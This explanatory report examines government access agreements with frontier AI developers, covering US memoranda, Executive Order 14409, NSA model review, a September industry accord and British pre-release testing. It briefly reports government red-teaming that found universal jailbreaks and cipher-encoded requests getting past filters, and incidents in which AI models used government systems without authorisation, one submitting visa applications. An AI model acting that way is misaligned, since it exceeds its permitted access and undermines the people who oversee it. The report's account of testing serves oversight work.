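# Government Access Agreements with Frontier AI Developers

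## What is a government access agreement, and why settle it before it is needed?

A government access agreement is an arrangement in which an AI developer lets a government body examine its models, systems or records. Most agreements so far concern pre-release testing, in which government scientists try out a new model before customers can use it and tell the developer what they found. The practice dates from the mid-2020s, centres on the United States and Britain, and is almost entirely voluntary for the companies. Some agreements are legally binding, while others only record what the parties intend.

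### Models, weights and stages of use

These agreements concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The frontier has no fixed boundary. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it picks systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It acknowledges that this guide could miss other risky systems.

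A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals, so developers guard them closely. However, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports a finding by the research organisation RAND that a company may be unable to keep its weights from a determined state without government help.

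During training, the model's weights are still changing. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, for example to write code or generate data to train its successor. Release opens it to customers or the public. These stages overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", so staff relied on it before it was finished. Internal use also continues after a model goes on sale. Earlier writers counted a model as internally deployed only if it was available exclusively inside the company. Charnock and colleagues drop that condition, because a model that customers can also buy may still be used for the company's most sensitive research.

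For a government, the important difference between internal deployment and release is how much information each produces. Release leads to user reports, press coverage, independent research and scrutiny from competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces none of these, yet *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the strongest systems will appear there first.

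Five public bodies recur below. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a small unit of the US Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside Britain's science department that tests leading models before and after release. The NSA, the National Security Agency, is the American signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those past a classified threshold of cyber capability. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, runs cyber defence for most civilian federal networks. The Office of the National Cyber Director is a White House office of a few dozen people. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*,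 it reportedly led much of the drafting of the June 2026 order that created the covered-model category.

### Testing, reporting and stopping

"Oversight" of a model covers at least three things, though public discussion often treats them as one. Permission to test lets officials set a model tasks and measure what it does. A duty to report requires the developer to tell officials certain facts, even if officials never get access to the model. Power to stop lets officials block a release or end a use that has already begun. A government can have any one of these without the others.

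A government can have access to a model without the power to block its release. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), issued in June and published in the Federal Register, lets developers choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "trusted partners", organisations selected for early use. The same section cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. If testers concluded on the twenty-ninth day that a model was too dangerous to release, they could warn the company, but the framework would give them no means of stopping the release.

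Warnings from government testers can still lead developers to fix weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers attack non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across the board) and ways to get requests past the filters by writing them in cipher, and that the companies then strengthened their defences. Testing cannot yet prove safety, and the AI Security Institute considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to serve as a certificate.

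Reporting requirements cover some of what testing misses. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither text specifies what a company must disclose about an internal deployment. An official who has a summary but no access must rely on the company's account. The Future Society, a policy non-profit, adds that no US federal plan sets out what happens after a report that a system has crossed a dangerous threshold.

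The US government has used powers outside the access agreements to stop or restrict access to models. By July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Horizon recorded that in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model. The executive order does not mention export controls. An official with only this kind of power has to base decisions on whatever the developer or someone else's tests happen to have revealed.

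### Four bases for access

The weakest formal basis for access is a memorandum of understanding, or MoU, a signed statement of intended cooperation that courts normally would not enforce. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, took this form. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* calls them non-binding. A company that withdrew from one would damage its reputation and lose goodwill.

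In a binding contract, each side promises something of value, often money on the government's part, and can sue if the other defaults. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that the US Energy Department buy dedicated computing capacity and negotiate model access with the companies, so that government researchers could work in a secure environment. A purchase contract could make the access terms enforceable, whereas a memorandum relies on goodwill, but it would bind only the companies that signed it.

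A statute binds developers whether or not they sign an agreement, and it lasts until the legislature changes it. Executive orders can also impose duties, but they are easier to undo. President Biden's October 2023 order required companies training large models to share safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

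An emergency order is an instruction that the executive issues under powers existing law reserves for urgent cases. The government can issue one overnight and compel a developer to comply. But the order does not on its own provide a secure room, a team with security clearances or a list of which systems to open, so someone must then improvise them.

Some undertakings fall below all four. In September 2026 the heads of the largest US technology companies signed a safety commitment that President Trump called "morally binding". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the commitment provides for external auditors, whom the companies can apparently choose themselves. The reported terms include no consequence for a breach and no model access for government testers.

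### Why agree in advance?

The clearest case for early agreement is AI research automation, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some experts expected a rapid acceleration that would leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

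More recent evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent months studying Anthropic with unusually deep access. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has already met that threshold; she works at METR but took no part in the study and has seen only the redacted version. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international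 coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

A developer could use an internal model to help build a better one, which helps build the next, and gain a great deal in a few months without selling or announcing anything. An agreement that takes effect only when a release approaches would never take effect in this case. Executive Order 14409 has this weakness. Developers may ask whether a model still under development meets the order's threshold, but the 30-day window counts back from a planned release to partners. The threshold also measures cyber capability, which is weak evidence of skill at AI research.

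Officials in that position would depend on the company to tell them. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, makes this imbalance central to its advice on AI crises: private companies control most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail, and governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency. A developer gives up little by promising access to a modest internal model, but it gives up much more once the model is its main advantage over rivals, which is when a government would most want the promise already in place.

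Ordinary procedure is also slow. According to LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes six months to over a year. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, while a crisis would require outside experts within days or weeks. If AI progresses at twice its historical pace, a six-month clearance takes as long as what used to be a year of progress. Horizon reports that the June order's companion memorandum told the federal personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside experts, which would shorten the wait if the reserve is ready when needed.

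Negotiating the legal terms also takes time. Under the order, the parties must settle confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure before a developer shares a covered model with the government. The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework, before any company had negotiated over a specific model.

Testing is faster than either if the preparation is done. The AI Security Institute says a light round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard round, with some manual work, also takes one to two weeks, and an intensive round with full expert attack can take several weeks. The Institute keeps to these times by designing, reviewing and approving its experiments, and drafting the reports, before it receives the model. It also wants a reduced-safeguard model, with refusals and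 filters weakened so that testers can see what it can do, and regular technical talks with the developer's evaluators, and none of this is easy to arrange in the week it is needed.

Meanwhile, a developer can change what a tested system can do by connecting it to new software tools, giving it a longer working memory or fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrow task), and some of these changes take only days. The institute treats such changes as reasons to test again. An agreement that allows a single test of one named version will therefore soon be out of date, and standing terms avoid a new negotiation for each update.

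Chatham House proposes "off-the-shelf" agreements, drafted in calm conditions and kept ready. Its example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A full draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it, so they could move comparatively quickly once they agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example supports the claim that early drafting saves time, but it is weaker evidence on compliance, because the Protocol is a treaty among states and an access agreement is a company's promise to a state that may also be its customer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) similarly argues that thresholds fixed beforehand in developers' own plans can trigger prepared measures, so that nobody has to invent a response mid-crisis.

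### The case against

Terms written early can become outdated. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it was industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and that it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit new directives. A month later the executive order gave CAISI's parent agency a consulting role and gave the NSA the decision on covered models. The Treasury, which had done little on AI policy six months earlier, became a lead agency. An agreement that named the responsible office in January would have been out of date by June. Measurements can become outdated too. Charnock and colleagues recommend two public benchmarks for tracking progress towards automated research, but note that the best models may already score near the maximum on both.

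Chatham House proposes keeping the purpose and main obligations fixed and putting the rest in modules that the parties can amend. This works for a renamed office or an outdated benchmark, but less well for a danger nobody anticipated. The American framework, for example, is built around hacking and would need more than an amendment to work for AI research automation.

The more serious worry is that an agreement can look like protection while providing little. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in the American framework if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot judge how likely these gaps are, because the White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains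 hidden* (2026) reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, and that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake.

Staffing is part of the same problem. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report for ABC News, found that it had neither a permanent leader nor a current programme of published research. An office with too few people can make little use of the access an agreement grants, however generous. Chatham House also accepts that the use of even a well-drafted agreement in a crisis depends on political will at the time.

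Companies, for their part, object that access exposes secrets for an uncertain benefit. How a developer divides its computing power between customers and research reveals its strategy, and early word of a new training run would be valuable to a rival. Charnock and colleagues warn that if it became known that one company had shifted computing power sharply towards internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same, and disclosure would then have sped up the race it was meant to make visible. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

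Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and share the details only with regulators and trusted third parties, over secure channels. That lowers the risk without removing it, and the remaining risk depends on what officials ask for. A leak of test results or a rough figure for internal computing use would harm a developer far less than a leak of the weights. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against broad demands than against early agreement. Broad demands are more likely when officials act in haste, because an official who does not know which records matter has good reason to ask for all of them.

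## What have US developers agreed to since 2024?

American developers have made four main sets of promises to the federal government since 2024: the memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed that year, a round of testing agreements in May 2026, whatever individual companies have accepted under Executive Order 14409, and a White House accord in September 2026. The public can read the order and the accord. Information about the rest comes from official press releases and journalists, whose sources are mostly anonymous.

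### The 2024 memoranda

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced a memorandum of understanding with each of the two companies. According to NIST, the institute's parent agency, the agreements covered access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring capabilities and safety risks and reducing those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called the agreements "just the start".

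The announcement is a few paragraphs long and omits most of the terms a lawyer would look for. NIST did not say which models count as "major", how long before release the testers would receive one, or whether a company had to wait for their results. It gave no terms for models that a company uses only internally, for publishing the findings, or for ending the arrangement. It also did not mention any duty for the companies to act on the institute's suggestions.

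The memoranda seem never to have been published. NIST's page, last updated in February 2025, contains only the summary. When the Congressional Research Service described the agreements for Congress in July 2026, it quoted the press release, presumably because it did not have the agreements. It also pointed out that the arrangement did not let the public see the tests and left out some frontier companies.

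NIST said the testing built on President Biden's 2023 executive order and on AI companies' voluntary commitments to his administration. The memoranda remained in effect after President Trump rescinded that order because they were agreements the companies had signed, but from then on the institute's access depended on the companies' willingness to continue.

### A new name and three more companies

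In June 2025 the institute became CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy over the same period from AI safety (for example, building human values into a system) to AI security (for example, protecting systems from cyberattack). CAISI renegotiated the two memoranda to match new instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and from America's AI Action Plan, a White House strategy of July 2025. In its public account, CAISI does not say which terms changed.

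On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the earlier ones, they cover testing before a model is public, assessment afterwards and joint research. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, or about two a month since August 2024. It did not break the figure down, so outsiders cannot tell how many different models it tested, how many tests came before release, or whether any led a developer to delay or change a product.

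Some of those evaluations were of leading models that the developers had not released. CAISI did not say whether these were products awaiting launch or systems that the companies meant to keep for themselves. Some companies' willingness to allow this testing is encouraging for anyone who wants officials to know about the strongest internal systems, but it does not show that any agreement requires them to allow it.

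A company that signs with CAISI may also be opening its model to staff of other agencies. According to the announcement, evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests, often on models with reduced or removed safeguards. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

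CAISI gave three purposes for the agreements: sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. In 2024 NIST did not mention competition but named the British institute as a close partner. CAISI's May 2026 announcement did not mention Britain. CAISI also said the parties drafted the agreements to be flexible enough for a rapid response to advances in AI. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the agreements include a procedure for urgent access or are just loosely worded.

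### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 describes the access scheme. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set the scheme up and required them to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. Section 3 does not order developers to do anything.

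Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tasks for scoring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning how it scored.

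The scheme selects models only by their cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. CAISI could still test such a model if the developer had signed an agreement with it, because those agreements cover national security risks more broadly. The order does not specify how the two channels relate.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework in three parts. Part (i) lets a developer ask about an unfinished model, which is the earliest contact the order provides for. The developer doesn't need to have plans to release the model, but it decides whether and when to ask.

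Under part (ii), the government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". A company could provide access for only three days and still meet this wording, though that would be too short for an intensive round of testing. The word "other" implies that the government is one of the trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more searching questions about their models' design, training data and results under simulated attack.

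The order places the government's preview before release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release. Much of the press coverage instead describes the preview as coming before the public release. Examples are SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and, in China, 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026).

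Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model on 1 July. The company plans to give it to trusted partners, such as a few banks and utilities, on 1 October and to sell it to the public from 15 November. Under the order's wording, the government's access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the partners get the model and 75 days before the public does. In the popular account of the order, the 30 days run back from public release, so access would begin on 16 October, 45 days later and 15 days after the partners got the model. Even under the actual wording, the developer's staff would have been using the model for two months before the government's access began.

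The window also depends on the developer's plans, so the government has less time if the developer moves up its release to partners. If the developer skips the partner stage and sells directly to the public, there is no date from which to count back the 30 days, and section 3 has no rule for that case.

Part (iii) lets developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define them, but section 2 directs CISA to help certain bodies get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These bodies include state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Section 2 also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The partner stage is apparently meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers can get the same model. This would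 explain why the order counts from that stage, and it makes the 30 days look as much like the start of a patching programme as a safety review.

Clause (c), which disclaims mandatory licensing and preclearance, limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give federal agencies, including export controls. It also bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government. A developer that thought officials had kept its model too long, or shown it to too many people, could not sue under the order and would need a separate agreement to rely on.

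The Congressional Research Service noted that the agencies must carry out the order within existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline, at least officially. A White House official said the framework was complete and that talks on next steps had begun, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

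On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it with the Office of the National Cyber Director. SiliconANGLE, relying on a report in The Information, had called the document a draft, and 高 wrote that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. "Finalised" may therefore mean only that the agencies had agreed on a version among themselves. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was then leading the work jointly with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries.

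Two people with knowledge of the discussion said Trump's advisers told the companies at the meeting that the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on such models, saying that openness increases competition and helps defenders. A developer can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall weights that other people have already copied. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, which makes this a large exemption.

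The government has not published a list of participating companies. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access to all models would go well beyond the order, which provides for access only to models past the threshold. The NSA has a practical reason to ask for more, because it cannot know which models pass the threshold without also testing some that may not.

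Attempts to get the framework's text have failed so far. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain, whose own testing depends on American companies.

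The fullest account of what happens in practice is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published in December. It reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or his sources, give dates, or explain what power the officials used. If he is right, practice now differs greatly from the order, which lets a developer release a model regardless of the NSA's view of it.

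VandeHei also said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Because the companies came forward independently of any release date, officials learned about a dangerous capability while research was still under way, which the 30-day window could not have guaranteed.

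### Is it licensing, and who checks the NSA?

Critics of the framework have focused on the NSA's role and on whether the scheme is really voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. It wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors, and suggests federally funded research centres such as MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

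An extra assessor would take time and money. The Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That addresses the expense better than the delay, since everyone involved would have to finish within 30 days at most. The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, because they already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, and the NSA's parent department would appoint them.

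There are reasons to leave the job with the NSA. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models by simulated attack. A public hacking test would show developers what to train for and adversaries what American officials worry about. The order also requires the NSA's director to consult other agencies, although none of them has a veto. But the NSA could keep the job without checking its own work, since people with security clearances could review a benchmark while keeping it secret.

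The Federation also objects to the lack of public criteria for trusted partners. Without them, an organisation that fails to get early access to a powerful model cannot tell why or show that it qualifies. The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This is easier to fix than the Federation's other complaint because publishing the criteria would not reveal anything about the benchmark.

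The dispute about licensing is harder to settle. Conner calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, described it as "soft compliance", saying that participation is voluntary in name but that a company can't realistically refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security. Events in June, before the framework existed, support her view. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models, and at the end of the month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

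The administration responds that clause (c) forbids this reading, and Trump has promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. That describes the order correctly but does not answer the objection, because Conner and Ji are concerned with what happens to a company that refuses, which would be decided under powers outside section 3. Public evidence suggests that officials have been able to hold models back when they were worried enough, but the arrangement lacks the usual features of a licensing system, such as published criteria, a formal decision and a route of appeal.

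For that reason, some critics, including several of the companies, want more legislation. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it evaluates models and calling for clear rules instead of changing, ad hoc directives. Anthropic has argued for mandatory testing and for giving the government power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard. Google has proposed that an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, verify voluntary audits.

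Microsoft signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, but by December it had concluded that voluntary testing was not enough. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law". The paper argues that the government should do the testing because the risks of such models are poorly understood and officials have expertise and sensitive data that others lack. Companies have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors. A developer that already faces informal pressure may also be better off with a statute, which would at least make the government's demands more predictable.

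### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord he called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

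Each company promises to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They should also give oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into other systems.

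The accord covers how companies supervise themselves. The auditor reports to the board, and under the published terms the government does not receive the findings. Trump seemed to doubt that outsiders could do much, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". CAISI had been doing so for two years by then.

Some companies, but not all, are in both the accord and the testing agreements. The table combines announcements from CAISI and NIST with press accounts of the August meeting and the September signing. Companies that attended the August meeting saw the framework but did not necessarily agree to take part.

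| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | At the August framework meeting | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Google | May 2026 (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | Not among the reported signatories |
| xAI | May 2026 | Not named | Yes |
| Meta | Not named in either announcement | Yes | Yes |
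| Nvidia | Not named in either announcement | Yes | Yes |

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) judged the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced room for innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust, given recent cases of AI systems hacking into companies. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had committed to them before. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

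Within two weeks the administration was using firmer language. In early October Anthropic told the government that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. One had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, the task force that coordinates federal AI policy, responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", they wrote in a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

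The statement cites "a memorandum of understanding with America's frontier SI labs" but does not identify it. (SI stands for superintelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.) The memorandum is most likely the September accord. If so, officials were describing incident reporting as an obligation, although the companies signed the accord as a voluntary commitment and its reported terms do not include reporting incidents to the government. The task force also named no statute or penalty. Companies may well comply anyway, since few would want a public quarrel with the officials who decide on export controls.

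### CAISI moves closer to the White House

While developers were making more promises, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had negotiated most of the testing agreements, became unstable. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the centre hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular systems, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

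In the autumn the centre became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to the people who make decisions on AI.

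The Associated Press then reported in November that officials at the centre had been told to answer informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who asked not to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the current reporting line is known only from anonymous accounts. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

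Some observers welcome the change because an office close to the president may gain influence and perhaps a larger budget. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that are awkward for the industry. That fear is hard to test because the centre has been silent since the summer, so outsiders cannot compare what the evaluators found with what the White House did about it. For the developers, the change affects who may learn about their unreleased models. The May agreements already let evaluators from other agencies take part in tests, so sending results to the White House may not breach them. Only the parties know whether the agreements restrict what political staff may see.

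## What does British pre-release testing rest on?

British pre-release testing depends on AI companies choosing to hand over their models, because no British law requires them to show a model to the government. The AI Security Institute has tested leading models, most of them American, since shortly after its launch in November 2023. The public documents behind the companies' cooperation are a summit statement and a few short memoranda.

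### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak's government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the summit, names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that models should be tested both before and after deployment. No company promised in the statement to give a particular model to a particular tester by a particular time.

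The statement also divides the work in a way that does not obviously favour Britain. Each government is to ensure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in its own country, and to share the results, where it safely can, with countries where the models will be used. On that reading, the United States would arrange the testing of American models and Britain would receive the results. Britain's claim to do the testing itself rests on a looser passage about working with other governments that have "relevant capabilities", and on its launch of a testing institute at the summit.

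British politicians soon described the outcome in stronger terms. In a May 2024 statement carried by WiredGov, Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons science committee, said the summit had produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". The companies may have given private assurances that went further than the published text, but MPs had no published wording they could use to hold a company to them.

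Computer Weekly reported that the committee was concerned by Politico stories that the AI Security Institute could not get access to some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee proposed that the next government name any developer that had refused. Access was patchy at that point, although the institute had announced in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had begun.

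Access improved over the following months. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before launching it in June 2024. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models". "Engaged with" is vaguer than "tested", and the minister did not say how long the institute had with each model.

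British pre-release testing also rests on a partnership with the American institute. In April 2024 the two bodies agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. Later that year they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a later technology agreement between the two governments, commits them to advancing the partnership. It lists measurement standards, a better understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges as examples, but not access to models.

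### The memoranda of 2025

In 2025 Britain's science department signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three developers. All three texts are public, so they are easier to judge than the American agreements. The memorandums mostly cover other subjects, such as AI in public services, scientific research and data centres, and each has only a short passage about the institute.

Anthropic signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* with the UK government in February 2025. Under it, the company and the AI Security Institute will continue a "research collaboration to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems", but the memorandum does not mention testing.

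OpenAI's memorandum followed in July and is more tentative. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) states that the parties' work "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute, for instance through "a new technical information sharing programme". The memorandum does not mention pre-release testing either. OpenAI described its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" various subjects.

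Only Google DeepMind, in December, put access to its models in writing. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to provide "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text does not define "priority", and the access is for joint research on safety, security and resilience, so it need not mean access before launch. The company also agrees to exchange information on "indicators of accelerating AI progress", the closest any of the three memoranda comes to addressing the automation of AI research. The arrangement runs for 36 months. Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the party to the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

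None of the three is legally binding, as each text states. Each is also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so confidentiality contracts or detailed testing terms may exist that the public has not seen. On the day the government published the Google DeepMind text, the AI Security Institute announced a separate research memorandum with the company. According to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the memorandum covers shared data and ideas, joint publications and work between the two teams, and builds on testing that was already under way.

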